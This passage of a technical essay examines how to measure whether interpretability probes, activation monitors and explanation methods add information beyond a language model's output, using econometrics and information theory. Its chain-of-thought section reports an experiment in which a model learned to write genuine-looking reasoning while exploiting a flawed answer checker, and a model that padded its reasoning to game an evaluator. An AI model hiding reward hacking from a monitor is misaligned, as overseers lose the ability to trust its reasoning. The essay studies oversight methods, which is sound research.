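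Suppose profits are a third of output, and in one year capital per worker grows by 3% and output per worker by 5%. The method attributes 1 point of growth to capital (a third of 3) and the other 4 to technical change, so output adjusted to remove technical change grows by 1%. If output per worker had fallen by 10% instead, technical change would have been −11 points, and adjusted output would still have grown by 1%. Adjusted output therefore follows capital in the same way whatever the economy produced. As long as the profit share is roughly constant, the Cobb-Douglas form will fit, with the profit share as the exponent on capital. Solow's estimate of that exponent was 0.353, and the average profit share in those years was 0.35.

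Shaikh invented an economy whose output, plotted against capital, spelled HUMBUG, and gave it the same profit shares as the United States. The same procedure accounted for 99.3% of the variation.

Solow replied by showing that the production function fitted the Humbug data poorly, with a negative coefficient on capital, when technical change had to follow a steady trend over time. Shaikh answered that the theory doesn't require a steady trend, and later produced a curve for the Humbug economy's technical change that fitted reasonably well, though it had 16 adjustable parameters for 38 data points. I think Shaikh was right about the original fit, and Solow was right that a production function can fail a test that restricts technical change in advance. Solow also said that the 1957 method was meant to "yield an exact Cobb-Douglas and tuck everything else into the shift factor", which more or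 less concedes that the method itself produced the tight fit.

A fidelity score has the same weakness when the tool's input contains the output.

This is a separate fault from biasing a coefficient, though one regression can have both. In the flattery example, a prediction from F alone is right in 82% of runs. Adding the output raises this to 90%, but the coefficient on F falls from 64 points to zero. If the target were the output itself, adding the output would raise accuracy from 90% to 100%. Someone who chose the regression by its fit would include the output in both cases and get the total effect of F wrong. Other extra predictors can improve the fit without distorting that effect. If judges differ in strictness and researchers assign them to replies at random, controlling for the judge should improve the predictions and leave the estimated effect of F unchanged.

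### When the control is a text

Text makes bad controls hard to avoid, because one document can contain the cause, the variables to control for, and the consequences. Suppose we want to know whether polite complaints get faster answers. Polite and rude complaints may be about different products, so we should control for the subject, but the text that contains the subject also contains the politeness. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) notes that the full text determines whether a complaint is polite, so given the text, the probability of politeness is 0 or 1.

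Estimating an effect requires *overlap*, which means that among cases with the same values of the controls, some must have the cause (usually called the treatment) and some must lack it. The invented college example lacked overlap among blue-collar workers, because none of them had a degree. If the control is the whole text of a complaint, there is no overlap at all, because complaints with the same text can't differ in politeness.

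Researchers usually control for a numerical representation of the text rather than the text itself, and a better representation can make things worse. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) prove a bound on the damage. For example, if the best possible classifier misidentifies the treatment in 1% of documents, at most 10% of documents can have a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Each document in that range has at least a 10% chance of being misclassified, so if more than 10% of documents fell there, the overall error would exceed 1%.

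In their simulations, a representation built from all the words put 99.98% of documents outside that range. Building the representation without the words that defined the treatment reduced this to 1.7% and made the estimates much better. Erasing every linear trace of the treatment from the finished representation also restored overlap, but the estimates were then as biased as with no controls, because the erasure had also removed information about each document's subject. Subject has to be controlled for because it helps to predict treatment.

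In *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022) use the term *treatment leakage* for cases where a treatment has altered a document. A researcher may need such a document because it is the only record of some confounder. In the paper's simulation, the language model GPT-2 wrote documents in which the treatment influenced some paragraphs and the confounder influenced others. The true treatment effect was 5.

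| What the analysis controlled for | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing that reveals the confounder | −2.3 |
| The full document | −7.0 |
| The document without the treatment's paragraphs | 3.5 |
| The document without those and some of the confounder's paragraphs | −2.9 |

Controlling for the full document was worse than leaving the confounder out. Removing the paragraphs that the treatment affected helped a lot, but in the simulation those paragraphs were already known. In real documents someone has to find them, and if the treatment changes the tone of the whole document, there may be no separate paragraphs to remove.

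The closest case to interpretability is *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026), where the treatment is a feature inside a language model. The researchers find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then turn one feature up or down while the model writes, for example, a comment for a council meeting, to learn how the concept behind the feature affects readers. Here F is the feature, O is the comment and Y is the reader's reaction.

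Showing the comments to random readers, with no controls, would be enough to measure the total effect of turning the feature up. But turning up a feature for politeness, say, may also make the comments longer, and they want the effect of the concept alone. So they have to control for the rest of O without controlling for the concept. This is difficult because a detailed representation of the comment identifies the treatment perfectly, but a crude one leaves out the side effects. They therefore measure how strongly each comment expresses the concept and remove the part of the representation that this measurement predicts. In partly simulated data, this gave consistently better estimates than the raw representation.

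Random assignment doesn't prevent leakage into a model's inputs. Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, consider an online shop that discounts products at random and then adds "clearance" to some of their titles. A model that reads the titles may predict sales well by detecting the discount, yet learn little about which products respond to one. The researchers tried penalising the model for representing the treatment. On the shop's real data, the ranking of products improved on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. In this example, leakage inflates the model's fit but leaves the randomised comparison of sales with and without a discount valid.

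### What carries over to interpretability tools

Holding the output fixed is wrong when estimating the total effect of an internal feature, but necessary when measuring what a tool adds for someone who already has the output. These two questions can be easy to confuse.

In the flattery example, F shifts the label by 64 points, but a probe that reads F perfectly adds nothing for someone who has the reply, whose predictions are right in 90% of runs with or without the probe. So a probe's failure to improve on the transcript doesn't show that the feature it reads has no effect. To find out what the feature does, researchers have to switch it on and off and let the output change.

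The refusals are the reverse case. If you know only that the model refused, a tool that detects requests for addresses gives you information about whether the request mentioned a weapon, even though asking for an address and mentioning a weapon have no effect on each other. An economist would call that association spurious, but it is useful to an auditor who has to guess why the model refused.

This affects how to interpret the hint test by Oldfield and colleagues, who kept only replies that gave the hinted answer. That was the right choice for measuring added information. But a reply can match the hint either because the hint changed the model's answer or because the model would have given that answer anyway. A probe that detected only how the model would have answered about the story without the hint could therefore do well on the matching replies, without detecting anything about how the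 model processed the hint.

The point about imperfect copies of a mediator also applies here. Suppose we compare a probe with a text-only baseline that gets the 90%-accurate self-report instead of the reply. The baseline's AUROC is 0.82, and adding F raises it to 0.88, so F appears to carry privileged information. The baseline would reach 0.90 with the reply itself, and F would then add nothing. When a baseline gets only a summary of the output, the tool may get credit for information the summary left out.

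The analogy with econometrics has other limits. Most probing is prediction, and a probe's weights need not be interpreted as effects. Without an effect to estimate, a bad control can't bias the estimate, though the probe's score may still be uninformative. Overlap also differs, because an economist has trouble estimating an effect when the controls predict the treatment perfectly, whereas a probe is supposed to predict its target as well as it can. Probing does have a similar problem when the output determines the target. Cases with the same output then always have the same target, so holding the output fixed leaves no cases with different targets to compare.

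An economist who wants a total effect can drop the bad control from the regression. Someone testing a probe usually can't drop the output, because activations recorded during or after the answer contain information about it. They can instead give the output to the baseline as well and measure how much adding the probe's reading improves the predictions.

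## Measuring information beyond the output

Accuracy is a poor measure of that improvement. In the invented hint example, the model did not report the hint's influence in 940 of the 1,000 runs, and the hint had changed the answer in 240 of those. Suppose a tool sorted the 940 runs into two equal halves, and the hint had changed 40% of the answers in one half and 11% in the other. The best guess for every run would still be "no change", so accuracy wouldn't change. But the tool would help an engineer who had time to rerun only half of the questions. Measuring the improvement in bits, the unit of information theory, would capture this help.

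### Entropy and the chain rule

The *entropy* of a question is the average surprise at learning its answer, where the surprise at an event of probability p is −log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. (Textbooks write entropy as H, but H here stands for the activations, so call it U, for uncertainty.) The hint changes the answer in 30% of runs, which gives

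U(Y) = 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.88 bits.

*Mutual information* is the average drop in entropy when you learn something else. For the output it is I(Y;O) = U(Y) − U(Y|O), where U(Y|O) is the average uncertainty that remains once you have the output. The *chain rule* then splits what the activations and the output provide together:

I(Y;H,O) = I(Y;O) + I(Y;H|O).

The first term on the right is the information the output provides by itself. The second is how much the activations further reduce uncertainty once the output is known. No tool that reads only those activations can add more information than the second term.

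We can express the hint example in bits by using the self-report in place of O. Suppose a tool correctly flags 180 of the 240 runs where the hint made a difference that the model did not admit, and wrongly flags 70 of the 700 runs where the hint made no difference.

| What you know | How the runs divide (changed answers out of total) | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the run | 300 of 1,000 | 0.88 bits |
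| The self-report | 60 of 60; 240 of 940 | 0.77 bits |
| The self-report and the tool's flag | 60 of 60; 180 of 250; 60 of 690 | 0.51 bits |

In the second row, the 60 admissions leave no uncertainty and the other 940 runs leave 0.82 bits each, for an average of 0.77 bits. So the self-report provides 0.11 bits and the tool adds 0.26. A perfect tool would add 0.77. The tool that copies the self-report has 100% fidelity but adds 0 bits, because it divides the runs in the same way.

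You can't tell how much information a tool adds beyond the output from how well it does by itself. In the flattery example, the internal feature F provides 0.32 bits about the judge's label by itself, but 0 bits once you have the reply. In the refusal example, detecting a request for an address provides 0 bits by itself about whether a request mentions a weapon, but 0.25 bits among refused requests.

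### Activations are a function of the text

The last term of the chain rule poses a problem because a language model computes its activations from the text so far, using fixed weights. Sampling makes the choice of the next word random, but once that word is chosen, the text and weights determine the activations that follow. Someone with the whole transcript, the weights and unlimited time could therefore compute every activation, so being given the activations would not reduce that person's uncertainty.

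This holds for any target, even one that no transcript reveals. To find out whether a hint changed an answer, the unlimited reasoner can delete the hint and run the model again. If the model's answers vary by chance, the reasoner may still be unsure what the model would have answered, but seeing the activations wouldn't reduce that doubt.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that the activations of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, under the mild assumption that no two inputs produce the same activations. They concluded that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT.

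Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of that assumption for the kind of model that now writes text. For almost every setting of the weights, different prompts give different activations at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position by trying possible next tokens until one produces a match. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method for future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is hard to compute.

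Few overseers can make practical use of a model's weights, so they may learn more from its activations than from the transcript alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows that activations and transcript contain equal information for an ideal reader who has the weights, but that the activations can contain more for a reader who doesn't. This is because activations also reflect the weights, where fine-tuning may have put a hidden disposition. The hidden-goal test by Hollinsworth and colleagues is an example of the second case, since its two models made the same denial but had different weights.

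This doesn't solve the problem for a company that audits its own model, because the company has the weights, but it still can't do unlimited computation with them.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measured the information that a specified class of predictors can use, instead of assuming unlimited computation. They motivated this with the example of an intercepted message in code. In the standard theory, the encrypted message has as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain one, since unlimited computation would break the code. But an analyst who can't break the code can't use that information.

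Choose a class V of predictors, for example all those that take a weighted sum of their inputs and convert it into a probability. Let U_V(Y|A) be the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V can achieve when it has A as input. The *usable information* from A to Y is then

I_V(A→Y) = U_V(Y) − U_V(Y|A),

where U_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise with no input at all. The class has to include predictors that ignore their input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed bell-shaped error, it reduces to the share of variation explained (multiplied by the total variation), which is the usual measure of fidelity for numerical outputs.

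Processing data can increase usable information, though not ordinary information, as when someone decrypts the message. A language model may also make information more usable as it reads a text. In the earlier example of the mathematical proof, a linear probe may be able to tell from the activations whether the proof is valid, but not from the word counts. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations can also contain a great deal of information about a property but in such a tangled form that little of it is usable.

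Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to several inputs. The usable information that activations add to an output is

I_V(H→Y|O) = U_V(Y|O) − U_V(Y|O,H).

This is the quantity to measure when someone claims that a tool adds information beyond the output. It still obeys the chain rule, and it can be above zero even when O is the whole transcript. Hewitt and colleagues also give the best reply to the bleak conclusion about BERT. Giving each sentence its own serial number would preserve all the mutual information, but nobody would consider the numbers as useful as BERT's activations. They therefore accept the theorem and conclude that probing should not measure mutual information.

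The drawback is that every result now depends on V, and the theory doesn't specify which V to choose. Pimentel and colleagues, who were estimating ordinary mutual information, recommended the most powerful probe available. Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. For oversight, the natural choice is whatever the overseer could run. If the only text predictors in V are word counters, the activations of any competent language model will add a lot because they encode the text's meaning. That would be usable information beyond the text, but it would reveal little about how the model produced its answer. Oldfield and colleagues try to rule this out with monitors that read activations from a replay of the same text, for example under a system prompt stating that the conversation is already complete.

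### Baselined and conditional probing

Researchers compare a probe with a baseline in two ways that look almost the same. Let B be the baseline's input, such as the output text or the self-report, and let Perf be the performance of the best probe researchers can train on a given input.

- *Baselined probing* computes Perf(H) − Perf(B).
- *Conditional probing* computes Perf(B and H) − Perf(B).

If Perf is the negative of the average surprise, baselined probing estimates I_V(H→Y) − I_V(B→Y), and conditional probing estimates I_V(H→Y|B). For conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues train two probes, one on the baseline joined to the activations and the other on the baseline joined to a row of zeros. Because both probes receive the baseline, the activations only need to supply what it lacks.

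Their example of a disagreement comes from grammar. A word's part of speech is usually clear from the word alone, but "love" can be a noun or a verb. Activations that encoded the part of speech only for ambiguous words like this would do worse than a baseline that looks up each word, because ambiguity is fairly rare. Baselined probing would therefore give a negative result, even though the activations would contain exactly the information the lookup is missing.

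The hint example can produce the same disagreement. Here the baseline is the self-report, and all figures are in bits.

| Tool | Information alone | Baselined | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the self-report | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags 40 unadmitted changes and nothing else | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Flags 180 unadmitted changes and 70 unchanged runs | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Flags those 250 runs and the 60 admitted changes | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

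Baselined probing would lead an engineer to discard the second tool as worse than asking the model, even though all 40 of its flags mark changes that the model did not admit. The last two tools differ only in runs where the model admitted the change, and nobody needs a tool for those. Baselined probing still gives one of them three times the score of the other, while conditional probing gives them equal scores.

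Hewitt and colleagues applied baselined and conditional probing to ELMo, a 2018 language model with an input layer and two layers above it. The baseline was the input layer, which represents each word without its context. For coarse part-of-speech labels, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the first upper layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore a loss of information that the input layer already had. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve upper layers, baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the higher layers. Conditional probing showed that the part of this information not available from the word alone persists much deeper into the network. For names and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend.

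In theory, conditional probing can't give a lower figure than baselined probing, because a probe with both inputs can ignore one. But for sentiment in ELMo's first upper layer, conditional probing gave 0.17 bits and baselined probing gave 0.18, presumably because of estimation error. When data are limited, a probe with thousands of useless inputs will tend to predict new cases slightly worse than a probe without them, so a small negative result is compatible with a true value of zero.

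Economists have asked the same question about rival forecasts for decades. One forecast *encompasses* another if the second has nothing to add to the first. The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* explains a test by Fair and Shiller, which regresses the outcome y on both forecasts:

y = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + error.

If β₂ is clearly different from zero and β₁ is not, the first forecast is redundant. A second test, by Chong and Hendry, checks whether one forecast can predict the other's errors. In the article's artificial data, the worse forecast had an average squared error of 8.81, against 0.17 for the better one, and its coefficient in the joint regression was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Comparing the errors shows which forecast is better, but only the joint regression shows whether the worse one adds useful information. According to *Direct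 Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023), the best weighted average of two forecasts gives zero weight to one that has no useful information the other lacks.

*At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) runs the test for a yes-or-no outcome by putting two predicted probabilities of recession in one regression. It finds that the benchmark forecasts mostly added nothing to the paper's own. Anyone with a text-only baseline and a probe could run the same regression on their two predicted probabilities as a quick first check. However, it tests only one way of combining the predictions, and a coefficient clearly above zero doesn't measure how many bits the probe adds.

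### Choosing what to hold fixed

How much information a tool adds depends on what its user already has. Suppose that in the hint example 500 of the 1,000 answers match the hint, including all 300 that the hint changed. A trivial rule that checks whether the answer matches the hint then adds 0.33 bits to the self-report, more than the 0.26 bits added by the tool that caught 180 of the unadmitted changes. If the baseline includes the result of this check as well as the self-report, the rule adds nothing. The tool then adds 0.15 bits if its 70 false alarms are spread evenly over the unchanged runs, but only 0.05 if they all fall on answers that match the hint.

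Each choice of baseline therefore asks something different:

- *The answer alone.* A tool can add information just by reading the prompt.
- *The self-report alone.* This shows whether the tool improves on asking the model, but the tool may be using the answer.
- *The visible reasoning as well.* A tool now gets no credit for what the model openly wrote. This matters a lot for hints, since Young found some acknowledgement of them in far more reasoning traces than answer texts.
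- *The whole transcript.* Any gain must come from something that the chosen class of predictors can't extract from the text.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, shows why the choice of baseline matters. It compares probes on the model's activations with a simple classifier that uses weighted word counts from the prompt. Probes on activations from before the reasoning beat this baseline only modestly, while probes on activations from after the reasoning beat it by a lot. The paper reasonably concludes that information about the decision appears during the reasoning and wasn't recoverable from the prompt. But the later activations could reflect the written reasoning, which the baseline never had access to, so this comparison doesn't show whether the probes found anything that a reader of the reasoning would have missed.

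Most claims about hidden causes call for holding the whole transcript fixed, using the strongest practical text predictor. Holding only the final answer fixed can still be the practical choice when a company hides the reasoning and an overseer will only ever see the answer, because the tool then only has to add to what the overseer can learn from that answer.

### When the evidence is the model's reasoning

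The same mathematics applies to tools that read text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much a monitor gains from a model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought, when it already has the prompt. Write C for the reasoning. They assume that the target Y depends only on the output and possibly the prompt, as when Y is whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. The gain in accuracy of the best possible monitor, δ, then satisfies

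0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;C|X)).

If the reasoning provides no information about Y beyond the prompt, it can't help. The bound is loose in the other direction: information of just 0.01 bits would allow a gain of up to 12 percentage points. (The formula uses natural logarithms, so one has to convert the bits first.)

It might seem enough for the reasoning to be informative about the output. Anwar and colleagues prove that this is necessary but not sufficient, by splitting the information in two:

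I(O;C|X) = I(Y;C|X) + I(O;C|Y,X).

The second term is information about features of the output unrelated to Y. A model's reasoning could predict every variable name in its code without indicating whether the code cheats. The researchers add that the necessary condition also holds when the reasoning was made up after the output or contains excerpts of it. So a strong statistical link between reasoning and answer is weak evidence that the reasoning led to the answer.

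The paper separates two reasons real monitors fall short of the best possible one. The *information gap* is the monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the model will do. The *elicitation error* is its failure to judge Y correctly even when the output is clear. When the monitored model is its own monitor, it predicts its own outputs exactly, which removes the information gap but not the elicitation error.

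In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on hard mathematics problems with a flawed checker that accepted any negative number as correct. Although suspicious reasoning was not penalized, the model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The estimated information shared between reasoning and output fell, as did the monitor's accuracy. Rewarding the model for keeping that information high kept the monitor accurate and prevented the cheating. In a third setting, where the model translated mathematical statements into a formal language, information and monitor accuracy were only weakly related, so the estimate does not reliably predict how well a monitor will do.

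The obvious way to earn such a reward is to copy the answer into the reasoning. The researchers tested this by telling a larger model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. A judge model labelled only 0.9% of the traces as deliberate gaming, which is reassuring, but copying the answer makes the measure less informative even when it isn't deliberate.

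### Facts that the transcript settles

If the prompt and output together determine the target Y, as Anwar and colleagues assume, an unlimited reader who has both gains nothing from the reasoning. The reasoning can help only by being available earlier or easier to read. The researchers say it is unclear whether their analysis covers monitoring for properties of the computation itself.

Denamganaï draws the line between these kinds of target explicitly. A *transcript-level* fact is one that the conversation settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. A *processing-level* fact concerns what the model computed, planned or intended, such as whether a hint caused its answer. For transcript-level facts there is a ceiling. Let T be the transcript up to the token where someone records an activation h, and let D be a verbalizer's description of h. If T determines Y, and the weights are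 independent of the conversation, then

I(Y;D) ≤ I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;T) = U(Y).

The claim holds because the transcript leaves no uncertainty about Y for anything else to remove. The activation is produced from the transcript, and the description from the activation. Each step can lose information about Y but cannot add any.

A benchmark made of facts available in the transcript can show how much of the conversation survives in a description, but it can't reveal any advantage that reading activations may have over reading text. Denamganaï notes that the paper's own main test has this limitation. In that test, monitors used verbalizers' descriptions to pick out true statements about conversations. The paper also includes a separate test with hints.

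The ceiling applies to information but not to usable information, as the paper also notes. This is why the activation monitor for cyber misuse could beat the text monitor even though its labels came from the text. The ceiling also depends on timing. While the model is still processing the prompt, T doesn't determine whether the reply will be harmful, because the reply hasn't been written. Activations at that point may be more informative than the transcript so far, at least for someone who can't run the model ahead to see the reply.

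Facts about a model's processing have no such limit, so a tool that reports them could add information beyond the output, but researchers still have to measure whether it does.

### How the measurements fail

The most common failure is a weak baseline. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with two baselines that use only the identity of the word. One was a set of word vectors that the probe learned from scratch. The other was fastText, a set of vectors already learned from large amounts of text. The table gives BERT's estimated advantage in predicting parts of speech, in bits.

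| Language | Advantage over vectors learned from scratch | Advantage over fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| English | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Tamil | 0.99 | −0.11 |

Both baselines encode the same fact, so a perfect probe would do equally well with either. In Tamil, though, the choice of baseline determines whether the result is a large advantage or a small deficit. The Tamil training set had only 6,329 words, so many test words were probably new to the probe, and fastText would have placed them near similar words. Whenever a probe beats "the text", the gap may come from the classifier used to read the text.

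Tests that use *residuals* can fail in a different way. These tests predict both the target and the tool's reading from the output, then check whether the prediction errors, or residuals, are correlated. If they are, the tool seems to add information. Suppose a model answers A and B equally often, and high and low readings are equally common for each answer. When the model answers A, a high reading always means that the hint changed the answer, and a low reading means that it didn't. When it answers B, the meanings are reversed. The answer and the reading together determine whether the hint changed the answer, so the tool adds a full bit of information. But the residuals are positively correlated for A and negatively correlated for B, so the overall correlation is zero and the test misses the relationship. A linear conditional probe would miss it too.

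Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a careful version of the residual test and acknowledge that it shares this blind spot, since it can detect a dependence only if the average relationship is not zero. They also show that the opposite error can occur when some outputs make both the tool's reading and the target more variable, with no other connection between them. The residuals then tend to be large together, so a test for any dependence between them will wrongly indicate that the tool adds information.

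A test of *conditional independence* checks whether one variable provides any information about another once a third is known. In their main result, Shah and Peters prove that no such test works in general when the third variable is continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the data look like, it also detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, no matter what the dependence is or how large the sample is.

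The proof hides one number inside another. Suppose a numerical summary of the output is 0.4173 and the tool's reading is 86. Placing the reading far along the decimals of the summary gives 0.417300000086. The new summary is almost identical to the old one, but it contains the tool's reading, so the tool no longer adds anything. A test that detects added information with the old summary will also report it with the new one, where there is none. Language models are close to this case, because the whole transcript determines the activations, but in a form that no practical predictor can use.

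The theorem doesn't apply when the third variable takes only a few values. With a yes-or-no self-report, one can test the 60 runs with an admission and the 940 without one separately. But a test needs an assumption when the third variable is a whole transcript, which almost never repeats, or the continuous numerical representation that researchers use in its place. The test that Shah and Peters propose mainly assumes that the two predictions from the output are accurate enough that the product of their average squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of cases n grows. This assumption is fairly mild by the standards of the field, but it makes the result for a probe depend once more on how well someone has modelled the text.

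Shah and Peters mention that conditional independence does become testable if researchers know how the first variable is distributed given the third. Researchers rarely know this distribution for activations they only record, but they do know it for a variable they set at random themselves.

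## Explanations that pass on the predicted answer

Holding the output fixed does not help with explanation surrogates, because they are supposed to predict the output, and a baseline that already has it leaves them nothing to add. It is more useful to ask whether the surrogate gives reasons for the answer or just passes it on. Most of the work on this question predates current language models and is about tools that highlight parts of an input or write a sentence of justification.

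### A message in the choice of features

The feature selection methods described earlier pair a selector network, which sees the whole input, with a predictor network, which sees only the selected features. Jethani and colleagues examined methods that train the two networks together, to maximise the average of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s).

Here x is the input, s is the selection, and m(x, s) is the input with the unselected features masked out. q is the probability the predictor gives to the answer y. R(s) is the number of selected features, and λ is the penalty for each one. If y is the output of a model under study, the pair of networks is a surrogate for that model.

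Suppose a bank's model approves a loan exactly when the applicant's income exceeds their debts, which happens half the time. An honest selector passes both numbers to the predictor. The predictor is then always right, so the log term is 0 and the objective is −2λ.

A different selector computes the decision itself, then shows the application's serial number if the bank's model approves and nothing if it refuses. The predictor learns that a visible serial number means approval, whatever the digits are. The predictor is also always right, but the selector shows only half a feature on average, so the objective is −λ/2. Training favors this solution, which gives the bank only a serial number as an explanation.

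Jethani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the input determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector that scores best never picks more than one feature. In their demonstration on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, a method called L2X identified 96.0% of the digits when limited to one pixel per image. The choice of pixel can convey the digit even though nobody could read it from the pixel itself, because choosing among 784 pixels can carry up to 9.6 bits and naming a digit takes only 3.3.

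Less obviously, joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. The paper's example is a patient with chest pain. If the patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, doctors should look at cardiac imaging to judge the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which of the two to show. The predictor then infers from that choice which rule to apply, so the explanation never needs to include troponin.

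In artificial data with a feature of this kind, three jointly trained methods selected the feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, though it mattered in every case. INVASE, one of the three methods, still had a higher AUROC than a method that always selected the feature (0.803 against 0.782 on the first dataset).

### Scoring the features and ignoring the choice

Training a fresh predictor on the selected features and testing its accuracy does not work as a check, because the fresh predictor learns the same code. EVAL-X, the check that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains its predictor on inputs where a coin flip decides whether each feature is removed. These random masks are unrelated to the answer, so the predictor can learn only from the values that remain. When it then receives a selector's choice, it processes it like another random mask. In the loan example, the serial number would give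 it no information about the answer, so it would be right half the time.

On MNIST, the check separated the methods sharply.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to the 10% that guessing would give. REAL-X, the paper's own remedy, trains the predictor on random masks from the start and lets only the selector adapt. BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X, included to show that the gain doesn't come from other training details. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the highlighted regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

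A low EVAL-X score doesn't prove that a method is encoding the predicted answer in the features it selects. INVASE seems to have trained poorly on the images and picked much the same pixels for every digit. EVAL-X may also score a method too low, because it has to learn to predict from every possible subset of features, which is difficult. When the researchers checked it on data with 11 features against 2,048 separate models, one per subset, it slightly underestimated performance, but this check isn't feasible for images with 784 pixels.

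### Evidence chosen to suit the answer

The serial number is an easy case because it has nothing to do with the loan, but a selection can also mislead when every feature in it is real evidence. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call an attribution method *class-dependent* if its feature scores depend on the class being explained. LIME and most other widely used methods are class-dependent. Keeping only the highest-scoring features for a class tends to discard the evidence against it. In their example, a discharge note implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the selection leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

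They prove the point with a small construction. A feature x₁ equals 1 in 80% of inputs and 0 in the rest, and a second feature x₂ is a fair coin. There are three classes. Class 1 is certain if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Otherwise, its probability is 0.5 and the other two classes have probability 0.25 each. Class 1 is therefore always the best prediction. The attribution method explains that prediction with x₁ alone if x₁ = 1, and with x₂ alone if x₁ = 0.

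| x₁ | x₂ | Share of inputs | Chance of class 1, given both | Feature shown | Chance of class 1, given that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.5 | x₁ | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 1.0 | x₁ | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.5 | x₂ | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.5 | x₂ | 0.9 |

In half of all inputs (the first and last rows), the explanation makes the predicted class look more likely than the full input does. The gap is largest in the last row. Among all inputs with x₂ = 0, class 1 has a probability of 0.9, because x₁ is usually 1. But the method shows x₂ only when x₁ is 0, and then the probability is 0.5. Someone who knew the method's rule could correct for this, since seeing x₂ at all reveals that x₁ = 0.

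This gives an exact way to say what it means for an explanation to *encode* an answer. Write v for the set of features shown and x_v for their values. The explanation encodes if, for some v,

P(y | x_v, and the method chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v).

In words, the choice of features carries information about the answer that their values don't. Puli and colleagues (2024) use a conditional dependence of this kind to define encoding. In the last row of the table, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.9. For the serial number of an approved loan, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. The definition covers both cases, even though the choice of feature supports the answer in the first and undermines it in the second.

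EVAL-X estimates the right-hand side, so it detects a code made of worthless features. But in the last row, it would credit the explanation with 0.9.

Things are worse if the attribution method has the true label, as it may when researchers run it on a labelled test set. A part of the input can then predict the label better than the whole input does. Jethani and colleagues found this with many of the seven class-dependent methods they tested, on heart traces, retinal photographs and discharge notes. They also prove that it can't happen, on average, for a method that works only from the input. So if a few highlighted features beat the full input, that is a warning sign, and it costs nothing to look for. (Estimation error can produce a small excess too. Methods that provably cannot leak the label exceeded the full input only slightly, which suggests that leakage caused most of the rest.)

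The proposed alternative is to choose features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to those from the full input. The practical advantage is less clear when the predicted class replaces the true label. The new methods did better on average on two datasets, but LIME and a variant of SHAP did slightly better on discharge notes.

Class-dependent scores are also useful when someone wants to know what raises the chance of one fixed class across all inputs, such as which parts of a molecule help it stop a bacterium growing. Much of the harm comes from keeping only the highest-scoring features. The flu explanation described earlier included the absence of fatigue as evidence against flu, so the doctor could see evidence on both sides.

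### Passing the test with an encoding explanation

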